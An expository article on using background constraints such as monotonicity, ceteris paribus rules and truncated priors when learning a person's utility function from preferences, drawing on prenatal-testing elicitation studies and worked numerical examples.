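# Background constraints on utility functions learned from human preferences

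## Learning a person's utility function, and the proposal to use background knowledge

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Doctors, economists and engineers try to learn such functions so that a human or machine adviser can recommend the choice that suits a particular person. They learn them from preference data, which are the person's answers to questions or the choices the person makes. These data are slow to collect and tiring to provide. A background constraint can reduce the amount needed. It is a condition that the learner places on the utility function from general knowledge, before the person has answered anything, such as that the person would rather have more money than less. Four researchers at Stanford proposed using such constraints for medical advice in 1998, at the end of a paper on prenatal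 testing. Conditions of the same kind also appear in economics, statistics and the training of AI systems.

### Utility functions and standard gambles

A ranking of outcomes is not enough for most decisions. If a person only ranks outcomes, any numbers that rise with the ranking represent it equally well, so averages of those numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this by comparing an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first gamble averages 3 and the second 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it look better instead. Medical decisions are nearly always gambles, so a medical adviser needs numbers that represent more than the order of the outcomes.

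Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derived utilities by asking directly about gambles. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. An interviewer offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some chance and Amsterdam otherwise, then varies the chance until the person is indifferent. Suppose that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, the lottery's expected utility, which is each prize's utility weighted by its chance and added up, is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. Since the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4.

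The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. An interviewer who starts with 1 and 5 instead gets 4 for Bangkok, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and both sets of numbers imply the same choices among gambles. Preferences therefore determine a utility function only up to its scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. This means that one person's numbers can't be compared with another's. Two people may give identical answers even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it.

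In medicine, the standard gamble often involves a pill. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives the typical wording. The person imagines having a health condition that limits their activities, and is offered a new pill that will either cure it, with a stated probability, or cause a painless death. The interviewer asks whether they would take the pill, and repeats the question with different probabilities until the answer changes. If death has a utility of 0 and being cured has a utility of 1, each answer bounds the utility of living with the condition. For someone who would take the pill at a 90% chance of cure but not at 80%, that utility is between 0.8 and 0.9. Researchers still use the method. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (2025) applies it to seizures in people with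 glioma, a type of brain tumour.

In a pairwise comparison, the person only says which of two outcomes they prefer, so the learner finds out that one utility is higher than the other but not by how much. However, comparisons are quicker to answer. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-3L in Jordan* (2024), a survey that put values on states of health, respondents took 40 seconds on average to make a pairwise choice and 132 seconds to make a numerical trade-off, in which people say how much of their life they would give up to be in full health.

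### How many answers a learner needs

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of utility functions it is allowed to return, fixed before it sees any data. Sample complexity is the number of answers the learner needs to reliably pick a good member of that class, with "reliably" and "good" defined precisely. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), which studies learning from what people buy at given prices and budgets, informally defines sample complexity as the amount of data an optimal learner needs to achieve low error.

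Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) formalize this for comparisons in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. Their hypothesis class contains the linear utilities, which are weighted sums of attribute values, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. Requiring nonnegative weights is itself a background constraint, because it means that more of an attribute can never make an outcome worse. The learner sees answers about randomly drawn pairs of outcomes, and it succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for example, it must have at least a 99% chance of learning a utility function that predicts at least 95% of new comparisons correctly. If people never make mistakes, a number of answers proportional to (m + log(1/δ))/ε is enough, where m is the number of attributes. Halving the permitted error therefore doubles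 this number, and adding attributes raises it roughly in proportion.

That figure applies to predicting answers. Recovering the weights is harder. Ge and colleagues prove that for many ways of drawing the pairs, no number of answers that grows no faster than a polynomial in m, 1/ε and 1/δ is enough, even if the answers contain no mistakes. A learner that chooses its own questions can recover the weights efficiently. The number of answers needed to learn someone's utility function therefore depends on what the learner has to get right and on who picks the questions.

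Background constraints are appealing because a smaller hypothesis class can reduce the number of preferences the learner needs to observe. But if the constraint excludes the person's real utility function, the learner can never return it.

### Why answers are scarce: the prenatal testing studies

The Stanford work concerned pregnant women deciding whether to be tested for Down's syndrome, and whether to have chorionic villus sampling (CVS) or amniocentesis. CVS was available earlier in the pregnancy. Both tests carried a risk of miscarriage, which the Stanford papers describe as significant, and higher for CVS. Estimates have since fallen. *Factors that impact on women's decision‐making around prenatal genomic tests* (2022) cites a meta-analysis that puts the risk at 0.2% for CVS and 0.3% for amniocentesis.

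Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, describe each outcome by five attributes:

| Attribute | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | none, CVS, amniocentesis | 3 |
| Status of the fetus | unaffected, Down's syndrome | 2 |
| Loss of the pregnancy | none, miscarriage, elective termination | 3 |
| Knowledge of the fetus's status | none, accurate, inaccurate | 3 |
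| Future successful pregnancy | yes, no | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 108 outcomes. Simplifying the model and dropping the very unlikely outcomes leaves 66. Interviews in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour, according to Miriam Kuppermann, whose study gave Chajewska and Koller their data. At that rate, it would take more than six and a half hours to cover 66 outcomes and nearly eleven to cover all 108.

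Several practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that people become much more likely to give inconsistent answers after the first few questions, as they tire. This is professional experience rather than a measurement, but survey designers still act on it. In *A time trade-off study in the UK, Canada and the US* (2024), on the treatment of haemophilia, there were only nine health states to value, yet each respondent was given just three to five of them to avoid fatigue. Chajewska, Koller and Parr note two other sources of error. Answers to a standard gamble are least reliable near the point of indifference, which is the point the interviewer is trying to find, and the final value depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities.

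One shortcut is to ask about each part of an outcome separately and combine the answers. Kuppermann, Shiboski and colleagues (1997), in *Can Preference Scores for Discrete States Be Used to Derive Preference Scores*, tried this with 121 pregnant women who were choosing between the two tests. The method worked fairly well for averages, with a regression on the scores for the parts accounting for more than 80% of the variation in the mean scores for whole sequences of events. It did not work for individual women, and the researchers concluded that anyone advising an individual should ask her about whole sequences. One likely reason is that the attributes interact. Most women who have had a miscarriage would presumably like to be able to conceive again, but a woman who has just had a child may or may not want another.

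Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. The Online Personal Utility Functions approach is meant to obtain one person's whole utility function through a set of online tasks. *How well do participants understand the questions asked* (2025) reports that when interviewers went through the tasks with participants, they found misunderstandings serious enough to undermine the data in 18 interviews (67%).

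### Classifying people instead of questioning them in full

Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998), in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, avoided a long interview with each new patient by not eliciting the full utility function, since an adviser only has to recommend a good plan. If earlier patients have completed the full interview, a few questions may be enough to tell which of them a new patient resembles, and the adviser can recommend the plan that suited them.

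The work lies in defining "resembles". Treating two utility functions as lists of numbers and measuring the distance between the lists would give every outcome the same weight, although some outcomes hardly ever happen. Chajewska and colleagues measured what a wrong match would cost instead. The utility loss of advising a woman from someone else's function is

utility loss = expected utility of her own best plan − expected utility of the plan that is best for the other function,

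with both terms calculated from her own utilities. If her best plan is worth 0.93 to her and the borrowed plan is worth 0.91, the loss is 0.02. Two women can disagree about a great many outcomes and have a loss of zero, provided the same plan is best for both.

The procedure starts with every function in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two functions is the average of the losses in the two directions. The prototype of each final cluster is the member whose best plan gives the smallest total loss for the other members.

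The data came from Kuppermann's interviews and covered 22 outcomes in a simplified version of the model. Of the 70 utility functions, 55 had no missing values. To put the functions on a common scale, the team set the death of the pregnant woman at 0 and the best outcome at 1. The best outcome was a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy, with the mother knowing throughout that no disease affected the baby. Using death as the bottom of the scale relies on the presumption that it is equally bad for everyone, so the method included some general knowledge about what people want from the start.

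For each maternal age the team studied, the functions fell into four clusters with no utility loss inside any of them. Of the 18 plans the model allowed, only four were best for anybody in the database. To place a new woman in a cluster, the program builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. In some questions, she says whether she prefers one outcome to another. In others, she says whether she prefers an outcome to a gamble with a fixed probability, which is easier than finding the probability that would leave her indifferent. At each step the program picks the question that best separates the clusters. It avoids gambles whose probability is too close to the utilities of women in the database, since those questions would be hard to answer.

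The paper shows two of the trees. A teenage mother is assigned to a cluster after at most six answers and a 45-year-old after at most five, whereas a full interview would have required 22 numerical values. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the tree gives only a plan and a stand-in utility function, and the functions within one cluster could be very different from each other. When the team built trees from part of the database and tested them on the rest, the utility loss fell steadily as the database grew. The loss was higher for 45-year-olds, for whom Down's syndrome and miscarriage are both more probable and small differences in utility can change the best plan. The verdict of Chajewska and colleagues, "quite promising", is about as much as results from 55 women support.

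### The proposal

The paper ends with a list of plans for further research, and background constraints are the last item. In many cases, Chajewska and colleagues write, "there are some obvious constraints that all utility functions should obey." Their example, from their own model, is the assumption that a woman seeking advice on diagnostic tests would find having a healthy baby more desirable than having a baby with a severe disability. They wanted to explore whether such knowledge could make their procedure more effective, but they did not test this or say where in the procedure the knowledge would go. They also allow that some women's attitude to the possibility of having a disabled child may be "very positive", which leaves open whether the assumption holds for all such women.

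It is unclear what the constraint would have added to this method. The decision tree includes only questions that separate the women in the database. If all 55 preferred the healthy baby, a question comparing the two outcomes would separate nobody, so the tree would already leave it out and the constraint would not save a question. The constraint could still put bounds on missing values, which could make usable some of the 15 functions that the team set aside. It could also flag an answer as a probable mistake by a tired respondent. It would matter more for a learner with no database of earlier patients, which has no other source of information about what nearly everyone prefers.

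### Utilities as random variables

Two years later, Chajewska and Koller proposed a framework that formally incorporates this kind of knowledge. They point out that traditional decision theory treats a person's utilities as numbers to obtain in full, so it has no use for prior knowledge, whether from experience with other people or "in the form of constraints". They instead treat the utility of each outcome as a random variable. Before the interview, the learner has a prior, which is a probability distribution over the utility functions this person might have, and each answer updates that distribution.

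They took the population to be a mixture of several groups. Within a group, utilities follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and a person's stated utilities equal the real ones plus random error. For a single outcome, the most probable utility u is then the one that minimises

(a − u)²/2σ² + (u − μ)²/2τ²,

where a is the person's answer, σ is the typical size of the error in an answer, μ is the group's average and τ is the spread within the group. The left-hand term penalises departures from the answer, and the right-hand term penalises departures from what is usual in the group. Suppose the group average is 0.6, the person says 0.9, and σ and τ are both 0.1. The estimate is 0.75, halfway between. If the person gives the same answer four times, with independent errors, it moves to 0.84. The prior has a strong influence while answers are few, and loses it as they accumulate.

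Chajewska and Koller fitted the model to 51 women who had completed the whole interview, and the best version had three groups. To check the estimates against known utilities, they generated artificial people. Estimates that used the prior had lower error for these people than estimates from the answers alone, and the error fell faster as the amount of training data grew. Chajewska, Koller and Parr then used a prior to choose the questions. Their program selects the question expected to most improve the final recommendation, and stops once the expected utility loss is below a threshold. With a looser threshold, it needed between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and with a stricter one, between 5.9 and 9.0. In the worst case it needed 16.

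The prior in these experiments came from other women's answers, not from a rule such as the one about the healthy baby, but the same mathematics can accommodate such a rule. When a woman turns down a gamble, Chajewska, Koller and Parr record her answer as an inequality stating that an outcome's utility is at least a certain value, and remove the part of the distribution that violates it. A background constraint is also an inequality, between the utilities of two outcomes, and the learner can impose it before the interview begins. If the learner gives zero probability to every utility function that breaks the rule, the constraint is hard, and no later answer can restore those functions. If it gives them a low probability instead, the constraint is soft, and a woman's answers can still show that her preferences violate the rule.

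## What a monotonicity constraint says and what it leaves open

In the prenatal model, the assumption that a woman would rather have a healthy baby than a severely disabled one applies to more than one pair of outcomes. Of the 108 outcomes, 18 end in the birth of an unaffected baby and 18 in the birth of a baby with Down's syndrome. Before a learner can use the assumption, someone has to decide which of the unaffected births rank above which of the affected ones. People usually decide this by comparing outcomes attribute by attribute.

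### Dominance and monotonicity

In *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement*, Geisler, Ha and Haddawy describe flights by price, duration and whether there is a layover. They assume that travellers prefer cheaper flights, shorter flights and flights without a layover. One flight dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, so a direct five-hour flight for $200 dominates a direct five-hour flight for $250. A direct three-hour flight for $280 is faster than the $200 flight but costs more, so neither dominates the other. Dominance is a partial order. It is transitive and never holds in both directions, but it can leave a pair of outcomes unranked.

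A utility function u is monotone if it respects dominance:

u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x dominates y.

The general knowledge about people goes into choosing which direction counts as better on each attribute. That is easy for price and much harder for, say, departure time. (Researchers also use "monotone" for a learner whose estimates always move in the expected direction when new data arrive, which is a different property.)

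The ≥ sign makes this the weak version of the condition. Someone who doesn't care about layovers satisfies it, and so does a utility function that gives every flight the same number. The strict version replaces ≥ with > and excludes both, along with some ordinary people. Geisler and colleagues mention a traveller who notices a difference in price only when it exceeds some minimum. Such a traveller is indifferent between a $200 flight and an otherwise identical $201 flight, which violates the strict version but not the weak one. This rarely matters for predicting choices, because a strict function can give the two flights nearly equal utilities and be almost right. It matters more in systems that reason logically from a person's statements, where a wrong claim about indifference can produce a contradiction.

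### From one comparison to a rule

Brafman and Domshlak, in *Preference Handling*, distinguish explicit comparisons, such as "I prefer this flight to that flight", from generalizing statements, such as a preference for automatic transmission in a minivan. A learner gets one inequality from an explicit comparison, but a generalizing statement about an attribute gives one for every pair of outcomes that differ only on that attribute. With ten possible prices and ten possible durations, preferring no layover to a layover gives 100 inequalities.

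All this extra information depends on a second assumption, that the direction of the preference is the same whatever the values of the other attributes. Decision analysts call the full condition preferential independence. A set of attributes Y is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes Z if, whenever a person likes (y₁, z) at least as much as (y₂, z), the person also likes (y₁, z′) at least as much as (y₂, z′) for every other value z′. A strict rule over an attribute implies that the attribute is preferentially independent of the rest. A weak rule is slightly more lenient because it allows indifference for some values of the other attributes, but never a reversal.

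Preferential independence can hold in one direction only. Brafman and Domshlak imagine a buyer who ranks four cars, from best to worst, as cheap Toyota, cheap BMW, expensive BMW, expensive Toyota. The buyer prefers the lower price for either brand, so a rule that cheaper is better always holds. No fixed rule about brand does, because the buyer prefers the Toyota when both cars are cheap and the BMW when both are expensive.

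The same problem arises with future pregnancy in the prenatal model. Chajewska and colleagues consider it generally safe to assume that a woman wants to be able to conceive again after a miscarriage, but not otherwise. A rule that a future pregnancy is always desirable therefore needs a condition:

u(t, d, miscarriage, k, future pregnancy) ≥ u(t, d, miscarriage, k, no future pregnancy) for every t, d and k,

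where t is the testing, d the status of the fetus and k what the woman knew about it. There are three values of t, two of d and three of k, so the conditional rule gives 18 inequalities. The unconditional rule would have given 54. The 36 that disappear are the ones that nobody had good grounds to assert.

### Ceteris paribus statements

People seldom spell out such conditions. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who once told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that it was better than a square table of much the same height, wood and price. This is a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preference. Brafman and Domshlak describe two rival readings. On what they call the totalitarian reading, any round table is better than any square one, whatever else differs. On the other,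 a typical round table is better than a typical square one, which requires a definition of "typical". They regard the ceteris paribus reading as the weakest natural one and the least likely to lead to unwarranted conclusions.

A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, is a formal way to record ceteris paribus statements together with their conditions. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect the preference, which are its parents. The person then ranks the attribute's values for each combination of the parents' values. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and who wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. Soup is the parent of wine. The statements order all four dinners:

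1. Fish soup with white wine, which beats the next dinner because white goes with fish.
2. Fish soup with red wine, which beats the next because the wine is the same and the soup is better.
3. Vegetable soup with red wine, which beats the last because red goes with vegetable soup.
4. Vegetable soup with white wine.

One consequence is that fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right wine, which the diner never said and might disagree with. Someone who finds red wine with fish revolting does not prefer fish soup "other things being equal", because the preference reverses when the wine is red. A ceteris paribus statement is worth checking against its most awkward cases before it is given to a learner as a constraint.

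Statements of indifference are riskier still. Suppose someone has no preference between a black jacket and a white one, other things being equal, but wants shoes that match. They prefer all black to a black jacket with white shoes. That outfit ties with all white, because only the jacket differs. They also prefer all white to a white jacket with black shoes, and that outfit ties with all black for the same reason. All black would therefore have to be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that no ranking can satisfy such a set of statements.

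The rule about future pregnancy is easy to express in a CP-net. Loss of the pregnancy is the parent variable of future pregnancy, and the entry for miscarriage ranks "yes" above "no". A basic CP-net also requires a ranking for the cases without a miscarriage, but Boutilier and colleagues discuss an extension that lets some entries stay blank.

### What monotonicity leaves open

Monotonicity determines the sign of a difference in utility but not its size. A layover might lower one traveller's utility by 0.01 and another's by 0.5, and both travellers satisfy the same rule. Nor does monotonicity rank two outcomes when neither dominates the other, which is where most hard decisions lie. Geisler and colleagues tested their learner on simulated travellers, including one whose formula was 100t + c + 50l and another whose formula was t + 100c + 50l. Here t is the time, c the cost and l is 1 if there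 is a layover. Suppose that time is in hours, cost is in dollars and a lower total is better. The three-hour flight for $280 and the five-hour flight for $200 then compare as follows:

| Formula | Three hours, $280 | Five hours, $200 | Better flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100t + c + 50l | 580 | 700 | Three hours |
| t + 100c + 50l | 28,003 | 20,005 | Five hours |

Both travellers want cheaper, shorter and direct flights, so no monotonicity constraint could tell them apart.

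Background knowledge can sometimes narrow this gap. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, treats statements about trade-offs as constraints on partial derivatives. A partial derivative is the rate at which utility rises as one attribute increases and the others stay the same. Let s be the hours that a flight saves and m the dollars that it saves. If both attributes vary smoothly, monotonicity requires

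∂u/∂s ≥ 0 and ∂u/∂m ≥ 0.

One of McGeachie's examples is a traveller who would pay $50 more for a ticket to save an hour. Read as a minimum, this becomes

∂u/∂s ≥ 50 × ∂u/∂m.

The three-hour flight costs $80 more but saves two hours, which are worth at least $100 to this traveller. The extra constraint therefore settles the comparison, and the traveller doesn't need to be asked anything else. Economists call the ratio of the two derivatives the marginal rate of substitution. For attributes with only a few values, McGeachie uses differences in utility instead of derivatives.

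The inequality u(x) ≥ 2u(y) does not capture "twice as good", because adding a constant to every utility can change whether it holds without changing the person's preferences. Utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 satisfy it, but adding 1 to each gives 1.8 and 1.4, which do not. McGeachie's objection is closely related. Attributes that a statement does not mention may add the same constant to both utilities, and whether the inequality holds then depends on that constant. Adding a constant does not affect rates of change.

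### Additivity, linearity and attitudes to risk

Monotonicity is easy to confuse with several other conditions on utility functions. An additive utility function is a sum of separate functions, one for each attribute. A linear function is a special case, a weighted sum of the attributes. The examples in the table have two attributes, x and y, each ranging from 1 to 10, and the background assumption is that more of either is better.

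| Utility function | Monotone | Additive | Linear | Attitude to gambles on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + y | yes | yes | yes | neutral |
| √x + y | yes | yes | no | averse |
| x² + y | yes | yes | no | seeking |
| xy | yes | no | no | neutral |
| x − y | no | yes | yes | neutral |

Additivity is a strong assumption about how attributes combine. As Brafman and Domshlak note, it implies that anyone who prefers milk in coffee must also prefer it in tea. If milk improves coffee more than sugar does, it must also improve tea more than sugar does. Monotonicity does not constrain strengths of preference in this way.

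Geisler and colleagues cite a standard result that, with three or more attributes, an additive function can represent a person's ranking of sure outcomes exactly when every set of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest. This condition is not enough for gambles. For example, the function xy ranks sure outcomes exactly as the additive function log x + log y does. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of (1, 1) or (10, 10), and another gives an even chance of (1, 10) or (10, 1). In both gambles each attribute is equally likely to be 1 or 10, so any additive utility function gives them the same expected utility. With xy, the first gamble has an expected utility of 50.5 and the second has 10. Attributes behave like this when they are worth more together, as left and right gloves are.

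Monotonicity is also compatible with any attitude to risk. Two people may both prefer more money to less, but one would take $36 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, and the other would gamble. Utility functions that always increase with money can represent either choice. If utility is the square root of the amount, the sure $36 has a utility of 6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 5. If utility is the amount itself, the sure $36 has a utility of 36 and the gamble has an expected utility of 50.

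### Gambles that monotonicity does settle

All monotone utility functions rank some pairs of gambles the same way. For example, suppose one gamble gives equal chances of $20 and $100, and a second gives equal chances of $10 and $60. For any sum, the first gamble is at least as likely as the second to pay that much or more, and for some sums it is more likely. The first gamble therefore first-order stochastically dominates the second, although it may pay $20 when the second pays $60. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) interprets this relation as agreement: everyone who prefers more to less and ranks gambles by expected utility is at least as well off with the dominating gamble. According to *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance* (2018), Hadar and Russell first proved in 1969 that the comparison of chances guarantees this agreement.

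With several attributes there is no single scale on which to set a threshold, so the definition uses upper sets. An upper set is a group of outcomes that also contains everything that dominates any of its members. One gamble dominates another if, for every upper set, it is at least as likely to land in that set. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) proves that this is equivalent to having at least as high an expected value for every increasing function. One direction holds because a function that is 1 inside an upper set and 0 outside it is increasing, and its expected value is the chance of landing in the set. For the other direction, the proof builds up any increasing function from such steps.

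*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) shows that comparing gambles by their joint distribution functions, which give the chance that all the attributes fall at or below given levels, does not guarantee that the gamble that looks better has a higher expected utility for every increasing utility function. For example, one gamble gives (1, 1) or (10, 10) with equal probability, and a second gives (1, 10) or (10, 1) with equal probability. The chance that both attributes equal 1 is a half in the first gamble and zero in the second, and the second is never worse at any other pair of levels. The second therefore looks better on this test, yet a person with the utility function xy much prefers the first. The definition with upper sets avoids this mistake because (10, 10) is an upper set by itself, and only the first gamble can reach it.

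A monotonicity constraint therefore ranks gambles as well as sure outcomes, but only when one gamble dominates the other in this sense. It does not rank the sure $36 against the even chance of $100.

### The healthy-baby assumption on a fixed scale

The utility scale that Chajewska and colleagues used runs from 0 for the woman's death to 1 for the healthy birth with full knowledge. It therefore imposes two hard constraints, because no outcome can be worse than death or better than that birth. The second constraint implies part of the healthy-baby assumption, since no birth of a child with Down's syndrome can score above 1.

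The rest depends on how one reads the assumption. Since Down's syndrome is the only condition in the simplified model, it has to stand in for "severe disability". The ceteris paribus reading is

u(t, unaffected, no loss, k, f) ≥ u(t, Down's syndrome, no loss, k, f) for every t, k and f,

where f is whether the woman can have a future pregnancy. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 inequalities:

| What the mother knew before the birth | Inequalities | What the assumption adds to the scale |
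|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | All six |
| The truth | 6 | Five, since one involves the outcome at 1 |
| Something false | 6 | All six |

The model contains slightly fewer inequalities in practice, because some combinations hardly ever occur, such as accurate knowledge without a test. "Other things being equal" fits rather poorly when the mother knew something, because accurate knowledge is good news if the baby is unaffected and bad news otherwise. If her information was false, the inequality compares a false alarm with a false reassurance. The inequalities for mothers who knew nothing are the least affected by this problem.

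On the totalitarian reading, each of the 18 unaffected births ranks above each of the 18 affected ones. This gives 324 inequalities, 18 of which the scale already guarantees. Many of the other 306 are trade-offs. For example, one ranks a healthy baby with no chance of another pregnancy above a baby with Down's syndrome and a chance of another pregnancy. The evidence for such a claim is much weaker than for the ceteris paribus version.

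Even where the constraint adds something, it may not add much. Suppose a woman gives an untested healthy birth a utility of 0.92. The constraint then caps the utility of the matching birth of a child with Down's syndrome at 0.92 instead of the scale's maximum of 1, which still leaves most of the range open.

The assumption also does not apply to the 72 outcomes in which the woman loses or ends the pregnancy. It would be a mistake to extend it to them by making "unaffected" the better value in every case. Chajewska and colleagues describe women who were very afraid of aborting a healthy fetus, and for them terminating an unaffected pregnancy is presumably worse than terminating an affected one. The status of the fetus is therefore not preferentially independent of the loss of the pregnancy, and the constraint must be limited to outcomes without a loss. The statistical model that Chajewska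 and Koller fitted to 51 of the women is consistent with this. It linked the utilities for loss of the pregnancy with those for Down's syndrome and for future pregnancy, although they warn that the database was too small to establish the true structure.

A woman's decision about whether to have a test that can cause a miscarriage depends heavily on how she compares a miscarriage with the birth of an affected child, and neither outcome dominates the other. In *Preference assessment of prenatal diagnosis for Down syndrome*, women who wanted prenatal diagnosis gave miscarriage an average utility of 0.79 and gave the birth of a child with Down's syndrome of unknown severity an average of 0.73. The spread around each average was more than four times the difference between them, so an adviser who assumed the average ranking would probably be wrong about many of these women.

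## Building a hard constraint into the learner

A monotonicity rule produces a set of inequalities, such as the 18 in the healthy-baby assumption. To make the rule hard, a designer has to ensure that the learner can never return a utility function that breaks any of them. How to do this depends on the form of the utility function, which may be a list with one number for each outcome, a formula with a few weights, a probability distribution or a neural network. A constraint that takes little computation to impose on one form can take a great deal on another.

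### A finite list of outcomes

With n outcomes, a utility function is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. If each utility is between 0 and 1, the possible points fill a cube. An inequality such as u₃ ≥ u₂ cuts the cube along a flat surface and removes everything on one side. After several cuts, the remaining points form the feasible set, which is a polytope (a solid with flat faces).

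Suppose a patient could have severe, moderate or mild pain, with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃. The background constraint is that less pain is never worse, so u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃. This allows only one of the six possible orders of three different numbers, so the feasible set is a sixth of the cube of possible utilities.

An interview gives raw estimates of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.70. The last two are in the wrong order, perhaps because the patient was getting tired. Constrained least squares looks for the feasible point closest to the raw estimates, which means minimising

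(u₁ − 0.60)² + (u₂ − 0.75)² + (u₃ − 0.70)² subject to u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃.

The solution is u₁ = 0.60 and u₂ = u₃ = 0.725. The last two must be equal because, if u₂ were below u₃, one of them could be moved closer to its raw estimate without violating the constraint. Their shared value is the average of their raw estimates, 0.75 and 0.70, because that is the single number that best fits both.

Statisticians call this isotonic regression. For a chain of outcomes like this one, they solve it by pooling. The learner goes through the estimates in order, and whenever one is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the estimate before it, the learner adds that estimate to the pool and averages again. If the patient had given severe pain 0.74, the pooled 0.725 would be too low, and all three outcomes would end up at 0.73. Estimates based on more answers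 get more weight. If the 0.75 came from four answers and the 0.70 from one, the pooled value would be 0.74.

Pooling a chain takes time proportional to its length. When some outcomes are unranked, as with flights that differ in price and duration, the learner instead solves a quadratic program, minimising a sum of squares under linear inequalities. Standard software handles problems of moderate size well. The learner only needs the inequalities between immediate neighbours, because they imply every other case of dominance. With ten prices and ten durations there are 100 flights, and 180 inequalities between neighbours imply all 2,925 cases of dominance. The main difficulty is the number of outcomes. Six attributes with ten values each give a million outcomes. A person who answers 20 questions leaves nearly all of them with no data, and the constraint can only place those somewhere between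 their neighbours.

Pooling also produces ties. The estimates now imply that the patient is indifferent between moderate and mild pain, which is hard to believe. Replacing ≤ with < does not help, because the fit then keeps improving as the gap shrinks towards zero, so no estimate is best. The usual fix is to require a minimum gap, whose size someone has to choose. If u₃ must exceed u₂ by at least 0.01, for example, the estimates become 0.72 and 0.73.

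A polytope can't represent an "either this or that" constraint, because it is convex, so any average of two feasible utility functions is also feasible. Suppose an office worker has one favourite temperature and never prefers a temperature further from it to a closer one. Utilities of 1, 0 and 0 at 21, 23 and 25 °C fit this description, and so do 0, 0 and 1. But their average is 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which has two peaks. To represent this constraint, the learner would need a separate polytope for each possible favourite.

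### Weights that cannot be negative

With a linear utility function, nonnegative weights guarantee monotonicity, so the million outcomes with six attributes need six inequalities instead of 5.4 million.

To fit such a function, the learner has to fit the weights under the constraint, rather than fit them freely and then change the negative ones to 0. Suppose a traveller rates a direct flight at 0.6 and a direct flight with a free bag at 0.4, and flights with neither have a utility of 0. Without a constraint, the best weights are 0.6 for the direct flight and −0.2 for the bag. Changing the −0.2 to 0 leaves a prediction of 0.6 for both flights, with a squared error of 0.04. Refitting under the constraint pools the two ratings into their average, giving weights of 0.5 for the direct flight and 0 for the bag, and reduces the squared error to 0.02.

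A linear function can't represent diminishing returns, or attributes that are worth more together. Khan, Dietrich and Wirth (2022), in *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge*, deal with diminishing returns by passing each attribute through its own curve before adding. Their setting is engineering design, where an expert can often say that a lower value of some measurement is better but cannot write down a whole utility function. For an attribute where more is better, the curve is

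u(s) = ((s − b)/d)ᵖ,

where s is the attribute's position between its lowest and highest value, b is where the curve starts to rise, d is the length of the rise and p is its bend. Utility is 0 before the rise and 1 after it. With b = 0.2, d = 0.5 and p = 1, an attribute at 0.45 has a utility of 0.5. With p = 0.5, it has a utility of 0.71.

Direction is a separate parameter in this utility function, so the expert can fix it while the steepness is learned from the data. Khan and colleagues note that a more common formula uses one number for both, which makes it impossible to fix the direction alone. Their function is still additive, and they expect the expert's real utility function to fall outside the class they can fit in most cases. They draw many sets of parameters in proportion to how well each explains the expert's comparisons, then choose the design with the highest average utility across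 those sets, rather than relying on the single best fit.

### Cutting off a prior

In a Bayesian learner, a hard constraint sets the prior to zero outside the feasible set. The learner then scales up what remains so that the probabilities still add up to one:

p(u | constraint) = p(u) / P(constraint) if u satisfies the constraint, and 0 otherwise.

Here P(constraint) is the probability that the prior gave to the whole feasible set.

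The results can differ a good deal from least squares. Suppose the estimates of 0.75 for moderate pain and 0.70 for mild pain each have a typical error of 0.1, and the prior was flat before the cut. The most probable utilities are still 0.725 for both. But the average over all feasible pairs is about 0.68 for moderate pain and 0.77 for mild pain, because it includes all the pairs in which mild pain has the higher utility, not just the ties. An adviser who maximises expected utility should use the averages, as Chajewska and colleagues do in their adaptive interviews.

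So after an answer that moderate pain is better by 0.05, the Bayesian learner estimates that mild pain is better by about 0.10. That may be sensible for two outcomes, but longer chains are more worrying. If the prior is flat over every list of three numbers in the right order, the average utilities before any answers are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For nine outcomes they are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. The designer meant to specify only the order of the outcomes, but the prior also makes their expected utilities evenly spaced.

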